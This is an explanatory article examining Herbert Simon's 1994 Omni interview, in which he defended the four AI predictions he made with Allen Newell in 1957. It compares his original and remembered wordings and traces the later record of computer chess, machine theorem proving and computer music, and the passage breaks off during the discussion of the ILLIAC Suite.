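# Herbert Simon's 1994 Omni interview and his verdict on his early AI predictions

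## The interview and the four predictions of 1957

In June 1994 the American magazine *Omni* printed an interview with Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found the field of artificial intelligence (AI) in the mid-1950s. Toward the end of the interview, titled *Herbert A. Simon* (Stewart, 1994), the interviewer, Doug Stewart, suggested that AI had a disappointing record. Simon called that a myth and blamed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for it. Stewart then asked about "all the rosy predictions from AI researchers". "Starting with mine," Simon answered, and he listed four predictions he had made in 1957 for the following ten years, about music, psychological theory, mathematics and chess. He said that all but the chess prediction had come true on time.

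Simon made the predictions in a speech that a journal printed soon afterwards. His 1994 account of them differs from the printed speech in several places.

SF Encyclopedia's *Omni* describes the magazine as a heavily illustrated popular-science monthly that also carried fiction. Bob Guccione founded it as a sister to *Penthouse*, and it ran from 1978 to 1995. The online text of the interview comes from a 2014 post on a Chinese-language blog, whose owner had earlier translated the piece and gives an *Omni* archive page as the source. No scan of the printed magazine or archived copy of *Omni*'s own page has been found to check the text against. The post contains typing errors ("emperical", and "spatial relativity" where Simon must have said "special"), but the lines about the predictions show no obvious slips. The *Brief Biography* of Simon from INFORMS, the professional society for operations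 research, lists the interview with the same date and interviewer. The interview therefore certainly took place, but the repost is the only available source for its exact words.

### Simon and his first programs

Simon was 77 and still teaching at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which he had joined in 1949, when it was the Carnegie Institute of Technology. He had trained as a political scientist at the University of Chicago, and his first book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947), was about how organisations make decisions. That work led to his best-known idea, bounded rationality, which is that people have too little time, information and calculating power to find the best option, so they take the first one that is good enough. He and his long-time collaborator Allen Newell shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975, and he won the Nobel Prize in economics in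 1978.

Simon told Stewart that he became interested in computers when he visited the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, in the early 1950s. There he saw Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw use a computer to superimpose pictures of aircraft on a map. The machine was handling symbols as well as numbers, and to Simon "that sounded a lot like thinking".

The three men's first program together was the Logic Theorist, which they devised in 1955 and 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems in elementary logic taken from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. To prove a theorem, the program first looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would become the theorem to be proved when its variables were replaced with other expressions. For example, replacing p with not-p in the axiom "p or p, implies p" gives "not-p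 or not-p, implies not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies not-p" as "not-p or not-p", so the result is "if p implies not-p, then not-p", the first theorem of the chapter the program worked on.

When substitution failed, the Logic Theorist worked backwards. To prove q, it could look for a known result of the form "p implies q" and then try to prove p. To prove "p implies r", it could start from a known "p implies q" and try to prove "q implies r". Such a chain was not guaranteed to end in a proof. Simon said the program found one "when it was lucky", and he thought human logicians were in no better position. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search without guaranteeing a solution. Simon believed that human thinking is based on selective search, in which heuristics pick out the few possibilities worth examining.

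In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. No computer had yet run the program. That year Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acted out its parts by hand. A revised version produced the first machine proof in August, on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, and went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. Moews and Shrager later rebuilt the original version and ran it, probably for the first time on a computer (*Executable Archaeology*, 2026).

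Its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was not limited to logic. Simon explained it to Stewart with the problem of getting to the airport. GPS first compares the present state with the goal and finds a 20-mile difference in location. It then searches its memory for tools that reduce that kind of difference, such as a bicycle, a helicopter or a taxi. If it picks the taxi, getting one to come becomes the next problem, and the telephone is the tool for that. The program continues until it reaches an action it can take at once. It uses stored information to rule out walking and the helicopter without trying them.

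### The speech and its argument

Simon announced the predictions on 14 November 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's national meeting in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule factory production. Simon gave the speech, but its content was joint work with Newell. A note in the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), explains this with a line from Genesis about the voice of Jacob and the hands of Esau. The forecasts were therefore Newell's as well, although Simon said "I predicted" in the interview.

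In the speech, Simon and Newell divided problems into well-structured and ill-structured ones. A problem is well-structured if someone can state it explicitly and in numbers and solve it with known, feasible computations. All other problems are ill-structured. Their essential variables may be words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Their goal may be vague, as when someone has to judge the quality of an educational system. Or there may be no workable procedure for computing the answer, which Simon and Newell thought was the case for most practical problems. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the main passages of the speech.

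This was an awkward message for the audience. Most executive decisions, and certainly most of the important ones, lay toward the ill-structured end, where operations research had made little progress. It had helped production-scheduling clerks more than vice-presidents, who still relied on judgment and intuition.

Simon and Newell argued that this was about to change. People solve ill-structured problems all the time without a guaranteed procedure. If they do so by heuristics, a program can use the same heuristics, and one theory will both explain human thinking and reproduce it on a machine. "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans," they wrote in the speech. Chess, mathematical discovery and composition were natural tests of the idea because people do them well without any feasible method of calculating the right answer. The forecast about psychology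 follows even more directly. If a program that solves problems as people do is itself an explanation of how they do it, psychologists will come to write their theories as programs.

Simon warned his listeners that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". The Logic Theorist was the one described most fully in the literature. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. He also mentioned a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one that played a fair game of checkers, several that played rudimentary chess, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois, which composed music. He extrapolated his forecasts from this handful of programs, most of them a year or two old, and from "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", and he was fairly open about it.

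Simon was less guarded in his summing-up. He said there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal that it was irresponsible to use such words of machines without defining them carefully. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his complaint as a claim that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered each charge in turn. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote their answer about the vocabulary, which was that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

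### The two wordings

The best early record of the forecasts outside the journal is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by an opponent (Dreyfus, 1965). Dreyfus quoted all four in full and proposed that the field meet in November 1967, the tenth anniversary of the speech, to compare them with the facts. Some later quotations, including Conversable Economist's, cut the fourth one short. The table sets Dreyfus's wording beside Simon's restatement in *Omni*, which was apparently from memory. Every forecast had a ten-year limit.

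| Subject | 1957 wording | 1994 wording | Simon's verdict in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A digital computer will become "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | "a computer would be chess champion of the world" | Wrong "by a factor of four": 40 years, not 10 |
| Mathematics | A digital computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | "a significant mathematical theorem would be proved by a computer" | Fulfilled within the ten years; he names no theorem |
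| Music | A digital computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | "music of aesthetic interest would be composed by a computer" | Fulfilled: professional musicians found such music interesting |
| Psychology | Most theories "will take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" | "most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs" | Fulfilled, though one "could quibble about the word *most*" |

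The 1994 wording weakened the mathematical forecast the most. The 1957 version required a computer to discover and then prove a new and important theorem, while the 1994 version required it only to prove a "significant" one. A machine that found its own proof of a famous old theorem would satisfy the later wording but not the earlier one.

When Simon restated the music prediction to Stewart, he left out the critics and changed "considerable aesthetic value" to "aesthetic interest". In the November 1957 speech, he had said that "a competent judge" told him the ILLIAC's compositions were "aesthetically interesting", and he then predicted something more. The restated prediction therefore required roughly what he had said the ILLIAC could already do.

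The other two changes made his forecasts harder to fulfill. The original forecast about psychology also counted theories that made qualitative statements about programs without being programs themselves. Simon left that out, which narrowed his claim. He also forgot, or did not bother to mention, the proviso that chess officials might bar computers from the championship, which would have excused a failure. Taken together, the changes do not appear to be a consistent effort to flatter his record. Simon, then 77, seems instead to have been reciting the gist of something he had said 37 years before, although two of the three forecasts he counted as successes had become easier in his retelling.

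The wording of the predictions began to loosen almost at once. Dreyfus quotes a 1958 paper in which Newell, Shaw and Simon restated two of them. They still predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important mathematical theorem", but they dropped the word "new". They also predicted that the music would be "regarded as aesthetically significant", without mentioning critics.

### Simon's verdict, in 1994 and after

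Stewart asked whether the judgment about music was rather subjective, and Simon said it was not. Stewart then asked whether he backed down at all on the predictions. Simon said "No," but conceded that he had been off by a factor of four on chess. When Stewart asked whether he ever admitted to being wrong, Simon replied that he did so all the time, and that his wife could not live with him otherwise. "But on these things I wasn't wrong," he said. Stewart reminded him of chess, Simon again conceded that he had been wrong "by a factor of four", and the interview ends there. It did not cover Simon's other famous forecast, made in 1965, that machines would do any job a human could within twenty years.

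Simon seems to have given a different account two decades earlier. Pamela McCorduck, a friend, interviewed him in the 1970s for *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. She writes in her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, that the four predictions "weren't soon to be fulfilled" and that Simon had explained why, "not entirely convincingly". She makes no exception for the three he claimed as successes in *Omni*.

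Simon returned to the subject in September 1998, the year after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher in Buffalo, was writing a paper on the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared in print, and Simon answered within about an hour (Rapaport and Simon 1998). Simon gave the reference, said that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test, and advised Rapaport to read the whole article to understand the reasons for them. He also volunteered his opinion of all four predictions, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in an equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons, and added, "(Some people never seem to learn.)"

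Simon defended the predictions in two separate ways, by calling them successful and by saying he would make them again. The first defence is that they came true, or nearly so, which can be checked against the record of the following years. The second is that they were reasonable on the evidence of 1957, which could be true even if all four had failed.

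## Chess: the prediction Simon conceded and the new date he gave

Simon's revised figure of 40 years for chess amounted to a new forecast of 1997, counting from the speech. That was three years after the interview appeared, and he gave no date for anything else still to come. He also offered Stewart what he called his "alibi", which was that he had found the field so exciting that he expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess", but this never happened.

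The new date turned out to be almost exactly right. Simon's alibi, that too few people had worked on chess programs, is harder to judge. The computers may also have been too slow, or the approach he favoured may have been the wrong one.

### Chess programs up to 1967

By the time of the speech in November 1957, two groups had programs that could play chess. One was at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In 1956 its MANIAC computer played a reduced game on a six-by-six board, without bishops or castling, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023). The program used no heuristics. It beat a beginner but lost to a mathematician who played without his queen. Around 1957 Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM wrote the first program for the complete game. It could defeat an inexperienced opponent, according to History of Information.

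Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program followed in 1958. Stewart called it "the world's first chess program" in one of his questions, and Simon did not correct him. Simon certainly knew it wasn't the first, since he, Newell and Shaw had discussed the earlier Los Alamos and Bernstein programs in their 1958 paper about their own. Their program's purpose was new. The three men wanted to find out how people play chess, so they gave the program goals and made it highly selective about the moves it examined.

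The program played badly, as Simon admitted. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus described the child as a novice, but Simon told Stewart that it was "a pretty bright one". Dreyfus told the story in his RAND paper of December 1965, though Simon placed it in Dreyfus's 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. The earlier date fits the rest of Simon's anecdote, in which a chess program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) beat Dreyfus "shortly after" he made the remark.

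That program was Mac Hack VI. Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, began writing it in November 1966 and gave it about fifty heuristics based on his own knowledge of the game, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. Dreyfus was then teaching philosophy at MIT. He had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and pointed out that the championship Simon had predicted was only two years away. In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged a game between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, which Dreyfus lost in 37 moves. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his sentence about amateur chess as the only comment.

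Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, doubted that it was a "mere" statement of fact and asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known a strong program was about to appear. Dreyfus was right about the wording, and the sentence was probably true in 1965. But he had used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that the field was close to a permanent boundary, so it mattered a good deal that a much better program arrived within two years. Simon watched the game, and the Chessprogramming wiki quotes him as calling it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", chess slang for weak players.

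Mac Hack's tournament results show how far chess programs had progressed. In January 1967 it entered an amateur event in Boston, becoming the first program to compete against people in a tournament. It drew one game and lost four. The tournament report, reprinted by the blog Chess for All Ages (2017), gave it a provisional rating of 1239 and said that its present programming "makes of the computer a beginner". Greenblatt kept improving it, and it later reached a performance rating of 1820, according to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*. Kuck's *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program* (1968) called it the first program to play "a creditable amateur tournament game".

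At the end of Simon's ten years, the best-known program played like a decent amateur. This was real progress from losing to a child, but very far from the world championship.

### MATER and the case for selective search

MATER, Simon's most successful chess program, searched only for forced checkmates and could not play a game of chess. Simon wrote it with his student George Baylor in the mid-1960s, building on rules that he and his son Peter had worked through by hand in 1962. Dreyfus complained that Simon's paper about those rules gave the impression that the chess prediction was almost realized. Papert replied that the paper was about rules for guiding human players and made no such claim. Papert's argument is stronger. Four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon published a paper that called the existing chess programs, including their own, "mediocre".

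The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mater* describes how the first version worked. It considered only checks, because they force the opponent to respond, and discarded any that left more than four legal replies. It tried the rest in order, starting with the check that left the fewest replies, and followed a line only as long as the number of replies kept falling. The longest possible line therefore left the opponent four replies, then three, two, one and finally none, which is mate. That makes five moves by the attacker and four by the defender, or nine plies. A later version also considered quieter moves that threatened mate on the next turn. The hardest mates required it to examine about 100 positions, which took an IBM 7090 about three minutes.

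Simon used arithmetic to show Stewart why such selection matters. A player has perhaps 20 possible moves. With 20 replies to each, there are 400 possibilities, and the player's next move raises that to 8,000. Simon thought that was already far more than a person could search, and said that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. Computers could search far more. Simon said the best chess computer of 1994 could examine 50 million positions before moving, but at 20 possibilities per ply, six plies produce 64 million. A machine that examined every position would therefore fall just short of looking three moves ahead for each side, while MATER could look nine plies ahead by examining 100 positions.

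Simon told Stewart that MATER found most of the brilliant mating combinations recorded in chess books, and that it "had the same insight as a human player". But in the only available count, the hand-worked version of 1962 solved 52 of the 129 positions in a textbook chapter on mating attacks, or about 40 percent. The later computer versions may have done better.

A more serious limitation is that MATER relied on checks to keep its search small. In most positions no forced mate exists, and its rules gave no help in choosing a move. Programmers later incorporated MATER into a complete chess program, and the computer scientist Monroe Newborn judged that it did not make that program measurably stronger. MATER showed that a few good heuristics could replace an enormous search for forced mates, but Simon's 1957 forecast needed heuristics to do the same across the whole game.

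### From the interview to Deep Blue

Simon was well placed to make a new forecast in 1994 because Deep Thought, the leading chess machine of the late 1980s, came from his own university. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and others had built it there before moving to IBM. In 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, but Garry Kasparov, the world champion, won both games of a match against it in 1989. At an annual tournament in The Hague in 1994, 38 people and 38 computers tied at 114 points a side. Humans still won that year's Harvard Cup, 29½ to 18½. Later in 1994 the program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a tournament, though the fast time limit favoured the machine.

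Some informed observers expected the champion to hold out much longer. An article on computer chess from the Deep Thought years gave 2022 as the date by which a computer should beat the champion, and its author did not think Kasparov would lose before the end of the century. In 1968 the chess master David Levy, also a sceptic, made a famous bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and finally lost to Deep Thought in 1989.

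IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first that a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied its weaknesses, won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two, winning the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

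Most people in computer chess had not expected Deep Blue to beat Kasparov so soon, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997). The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who commentated for the audience, had thought Kasparov would win quite easily. But he wrote in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that the human's defeat had been inevitable, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007".

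Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the year Simon had named, but the win did not make it world champion. A challenger for the title normally had to qualify through a series of matches against other leading players. IBM instead offered Kasparov a large sum for a private match, and his title was never at stake. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that IBM "bought the right to play Kasparov; they did not earn it," and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat the other top grandmasters. No computer has held the title. Taken literally, Simon's forecast therefore failed in 1997 too, unless the 1957 proviso about the rules applies. But Simon evidently meant that a computer would outplay the best human.

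Even on that reading, the exact year was partly luck. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. He lost the last game in 19 moves after an opening blunder, probably because he played two familiar moves in the wrong order. If he had played slightly more steadily, he might have delayed the result by a few years, but probably not many. Three matches between leading players and commercial programs were drawn in 2002 and 2003, and programs won decisively in 2005 and 2006.

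### Testing the alibi

Simon's alibi implies that more work on computer chess would have brought the date forward. The evidence on how much work people did is thin and mixed. According to the Computer History Museum, students at almost every major American university could use a computer by the early 1960s, and research on chess grew as a result. ChessBase describes defeating the world champion as one of the first "grand challenge" problems in AI, and several of the most eminent computer scientists of the time worked on computer chess. A national computer chess championship began in 1970. Newborn, in *Summary of the ACM Sixth U.S. Computer Chess Championship*, reported twelve teams at the 1975 event.

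These projects were small, however. Greenblatt wrote Mac Hack in the time left over from his other research. A program by just two men, David Slate and Larry Atkin, won five of the first six national championships. Simon was right that there was nothing like a huge increase in effort, at least in the ten years his forecast covered.

Simon himself put little effort into building stronger chess programs. Dreyfus noted in 1965 that the Newell, Shaw and Simon program had not improved in five years. Gobet, a psychologist who had worked with Simon, explains in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Simon studied chess to understand human thought and had no ambition to build strong programs for their own sake. Simon's best chess programmer, Baylor, also left the subject. He recalled that he wrote his doctoral thesis on mental imagery, although he knew Simon would have preferred him to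 continue with chess.

Simon seems to have had another defence of the prediction. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, had laughed when he heard the forecast, because he saw nothing in the 1950s program that resembled even master play. As Berliner remembered it, whenever he raised the matter with Simon in later years, Simon answered that such predictions were important because they "galvanized the field". This defence fits awkwardly with the alibi, which is that the field was not galvanized.

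Hardware is a bigger problem for this excuse. Mac Hack evaluated about 10 positions a second on a computer with very little memory. Thirty years later, Deep Blue used 512 custom chess chips to evaluate about 200 million a second, 20 million times as many. No number of extra programmers could have reached that speed on a 1967 machine.

Better algorithms also contributed, and here more effort could have helped. The most important was alpha-beta search, which lets a program reject a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than the best one found so far. The program skips the remaining replies and still makes the same final choice as if it had examined everything. Newell and Simon were among several researchers who came up with the idea independently, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's page on Simon. Together with other reductions, it allowed Deep Blue to search as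 if each position had only four or five continuations. Cutting the continuations from 20 to five reduces a six-ply search from 64 million positions to 15,625, a factor of about 4,000. Programmers already knew about alpha-beta by the early 1960s, though, so a lack of effort on it cannot explain much of the delay.

Simon's excuse therefore holds only if heuristics could have made up for slow machines, letting a 1967 program play like a champion while examining very few positions. Simon believed this in 1957, and his whole argument in the speech rested on it. Berliner had spent years on programs that analysed positions in a human style, and he came to think there had been "really no hope" for that approach until machines could learn, because a programmer adjusting the rules by hand could not grasp their complexity. More people might have brought the date forward somewhat, but it is hard to see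 how they could have brought it anywhere near 1967.

### Brute force or knowledge

Deep Blue's victory was also awkward for Simon because it examined billions of positions per move, which was hardly the kind of selective search he had in mind in 1957. Gobet reports that Simon was pleased to see his prediction vindicated but disappointed that brute-force search had won, rather than heuristics. According to Gobet, Simon liked to point out that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error. (The interval was 40 years, as Simon had said in *Omni*, so the slip may be Gobet's.) Gobet is a good witness to Simon's attitude because the two had met almost weekly in the early 1990s.

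In print, Simon denied that brute force was the main explanation for Deep Blue's play. In an article three months after the match, he and Munakata, a computer scientist at Cleveland State University, asked why Deep Blue played so much better than it had in 1996. Its speed had doubled, but this added less than one ply (a move by one player) to the depth of its search. If each position has *b* continuations, a search of *d* plies covers about *b* to the power *d* positions, so doubling the number of positions adds only log 2 / log *b* to the depth. This is 0.5 of a ply for *b* = 4 and 0.43 for *b* = 5.

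Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement to added chess knowledge. Deep Blue had a large library of openings and better ways to evaluate the positions at the end of its search. They thought the most important change was that it could recognize different types of position and weigh their features accordingly. A bishop, for example, may be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. Deep Blue also seemed to search some lines very deeply and narrowly.

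Their case has independent support. IBM had hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on Deep Blue's chess knowledge, and Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, also thought the biggest advances were in how the program evaluated positions.

But the argument covers only one year, and the same formula gives a very different result over the whole period. With four or five continuations per ply, the 20-million-fold increase in speed between Mac Hack and Deep Blue adds between ten and twelve plies. Knowledge may well explain why Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 after losing to him in 1996, but speed explains much better how a computer became strong enough to play him. Simon and Munakata partly conceded this when they wrote that Deep Blue's basic strategy was "not meant to imitate a human", and that it remained far behind people in recognizing patterns. Simon's reported disappointment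 seems closer to the truth about Deep Blue than his published defence of it.

The last major match between a champion and a computer was in 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik lost to a program running on an ordinary desktop machine. A program on a mobile phone can now beat the strongest players in the world. Selective search has also returned, in the way Berliner thought necessary. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that had learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading conventional engine while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

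## A theorem, music and psychology: the predictions Simon counted as fulfilled

Simon told Stewart that the other three predictions, unlike the chess forecast, had come true by their deadline of November 1967. For music, he described a test he had carried out himself, and for psychology, he mentioned GPS. He gave no evidence for the mathematics prediction and did not name the theorem.

### The theorem Simon did not name

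Simon did not name the theorem in 1998 either, when he and Rapaport corresponded about the predictions. Colton, a computer scientist who had talked to Simon, reports in his survey *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* only that Simon was sorry programmers had largely abandoned heuristics for methods that are certain to find a proof eventually but get bogged down on hard problems. (Colton dates the remark to 2002, but Simon died in 2001, so the date must be a mistake.) If Simon identified his theorem anywhere else, the statement is hard to find, so there are only candidates to consider.

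The most famous machine proof of the 1950s was the Logic Theorist's proof of theorem 2.85 in *Principia Mathematica*. The theorem states that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. The program's proof was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. In October 1956 Simon wrote to Russell that the program's solutions involved "genuine 'discovery'", according to *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of Simon's memoirs. Newell, Shaw and Simon also submitted an article about the proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author, and by Colton's account the journal refused it for that reason. But the proof came a year before the speech, and the theorem was already decades old, so it cannot fulfill either wording of the prediction.

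The letter to Russell helps clarify what the forecast meant. In it, Simon used "discovery" for a program finding a proof of a theorem that people had given it, and he used the word the same way in the 1957 speech. "Discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" might therefore mean only that a machine would find the first proof of a statement, though the more natural reading is that it would also come up with the statement. Fortune (1958) used almost the same phrase, writing that a computer might "someday" discover and prove "a brand-new mathematical theorem", but it was more careful than Simon in setting no date.

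Two later programs were better at proving theorems, but the theorems were old ones. The logician Hao Wang's program took less than five minutes to prove all 52 of the *Principia* theorems on which Newell, Shaw and Simon had tested the Logic Theorist, which had proved 38. Dreyfus called Wang's program the greatest achievement in the field and stressed that it used no heuristics. Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Theorem Machine proved school theorems, such as that the line through the midpoints of a trapezoid's diagonals bisects any side it meets. Papert thought that some high school students might envy its ability. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving "interesting theorems in number theory" three years later. Dreyfus cited this as a forecast that had already failed.

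### The dispute over the pons asinorum

People also credited Gelernter's program with a proof that came from elsewhere. The *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses, is Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Schoolbooks usually prove it by drawing a line from the top of the triangle to the base. The proof credited to the program needs no extra line. It compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with the same triangle read in the order ACB. Side AB matches AC, angle A matches itself, and AC matches AB. The two triangles are therefore congruent, and angle B equals angle C.

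In a book review, W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, attributed this proof to Gelernter's program. He wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice it, and that this settled "forever the question whether a machine can really produce something new". Dreyfus found that the proof went back to Pappus, in about AD 300. He also thought it trivial and concluded that the field was "still a long way" from the important theorem due by 1967.

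In a scathing reply in January 1968, Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had left out a sentence in which Ashby said the proof took about three lines, so Ashby could hardly have been passing it off as a deep result. Gelernter had never mentioned the *pons asinorum*. Marvin Minsky had proposed some heuristic rules for geometry at a summer meeting on AI at Dartmouth College in 1956. Before anyone had written a program, people at the meeting worked through the rules by hand and, to their surprise, arrived at the proof. As the story spread, Papert wrote, "Minsky's rules suggested" gradually became "a computer invented an elegant new proof".

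Papert was right about Ashby's candour and about Gelernter, but his account of the proof's history makes the proof even weaker evidence for Simon's forecast. No computer had found it, it predated Simon's speech, and Papert himself admitted that it was "not entirely new". Dreyfus's conclusion still holds. Simon's ten years had just run out when Papert wrote, and Papert offered no better theorem in the surviving part of his section on the subject.

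### SAM's lemma

A better example is SAM, short for "semi-automated mathematics", a series of programs developed in the 1960s by the Applied Logic Corporation in Princeton. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967) describes the fifth, SAM V. A mathematician sat at a screen and guided the proof, while the program worked out some of the smaller steps. Its AUTO-LOGIC routine derived new statements from a given set and kept only those it could neither simplify further nor dismiss as trivial. It could also test a formula by assuming it was false and looking for a contradiction. Bennett and colleagues expected some of the statements it generated to be new theorems of interest to mathematicians.

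At least one was. *Semi-Automated Mathematics*, a 1969 paper, reports that SAM V's "most notable success" was solving an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. The result became known as SAM's lemma and appears under that name in a set of problems for theorem-proving programs at Netlib (1988), an archive of mathematical software.

SAM's lemma is the strongest candidate within the ten years Simon allowed. The SAM V project ended in September 1966, so the result probably met the deadline, although the paper appeared after it. A routine that derives consequences from axioms finds a statement and proves it at the same time, which comes close to "discover and prove" in the full sense. But a mathematician was guiding the program, and a lemma in lattice theory is hard to call an important theorem, so the forecast failed by the 1957 wording. The 1994 wording required only that a computer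 prove a "significant" theorem, and by that standard Simon had an arguable case, although nothing suggests that he was thinking of SAM's lemma.

### Machine theorems after 1967

*The colorful life of the four-color theorem*, by Bailey and Borwein, recounts that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave the first proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. A computer spent about 1,200 hours checking some 1,500 configurations, far too many to check by hand. Appel and Haken had worked out the argument that made those checks sufficient, so the computer did only part of the proof and made none of the discoveries.

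The computer played a larger role in solving the Robbins problem. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain short set of equations was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) reports that EQP, a program William McCune ran at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, found a proof in October 1996. The search took about eight days. An earlier researcher, with some help from theorem-proving programs, had found two simpler conditions, either of which would settle the question, and EQP proved one of them. This result fulfilled the 1994 wording of the prediction with little room for dispute, two years after the interview in which Simon counted it as long fulfilled.

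A year later, in the mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) picked the Robbins proof as the closest match to the 1957 forecast, but noted that the program had not discovered the theorem. In 2002, Colton came to a similar conclusion about the whole field. Programs had proved important theorems that people had proposed. The program Graffiti had proposed conjectures about networks that led to more than 60 papers, but it could not prove them. A few programs had done both, in plane geometry for example, but not for any theorem that mathematicians generally considered important. Colton thought one reason was that researchers had put much more work into proving theorems by machine than into finding ones worth proving.

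AI systems began to both formulate conjectures and prove them in the mid-2020s. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in theoretical physics where OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro simplified a series of expressions, noticed a pattern and conjectured a formula that covered every case. Another version of the model then independently derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. Physicists had chosen the problem and set it up. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that algorithms sometimes formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with little human help. The magazine considered none of the results up to then a major breakthrough.

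Within months AI was settling famous problems. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1884, concerns when a transformation made up of polynomials has an inverse that is also made up of polynomials. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample, a set of three polynomials short enough for a post on X, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than fifty years, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

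These results are important, but people had posed both problems, and the machines found only a proof and a counterexample. The Robbins proof fulfilled the 1957 forecast 29 years late if "discover" means only finding the first proof, as Simon's own usage allows. If the machine must also find the statement to be proved, the forecast was not fulfilled until work like the GPT-5.2 formula, almost sixty years after the deadline.

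### The ILLIAC's music

The *ILLIAC Suite* is a string quartet that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson made with the University of Illinois's ILLIAC computer in 1955 and 1956. Hiller was a chemist who had also studied composition. In their basic method, the computer generated random numbers that stood for pitches and checked each one against rules they had programmed. For the passages in the style of Palestrina, the sixteenth-century composer, these were textbook rules of counterpoint, which forbid certain intervals and certain parallel movements between voices. When a note broke a rule, the computer tried another. If it could find no acceptable note, it discarded what it had written and started again.

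Hiller and Isaacson called the four movements "experiments", and each tests a different method. The first consists of simple melodies, alone and then in combination. The second introduces the rules of counterpoint one at a time, so the music begins in disorder and gradually becomes correct. The third adds rhythm, dynamics and more modern harmony. The fourth replaces counterpoint with notes selected by probabilities that can depend on the notes before them, a technique called a Markov chain.

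Simon credited the *Computer Cantata* to the same two men, but Hiller wrote the program for that 1963 piece with Robert Baker. The date matters a little because the *ILLIAC Suite* was complete before Simon made his prediction, so only the *Cantata* falls within the ten years.

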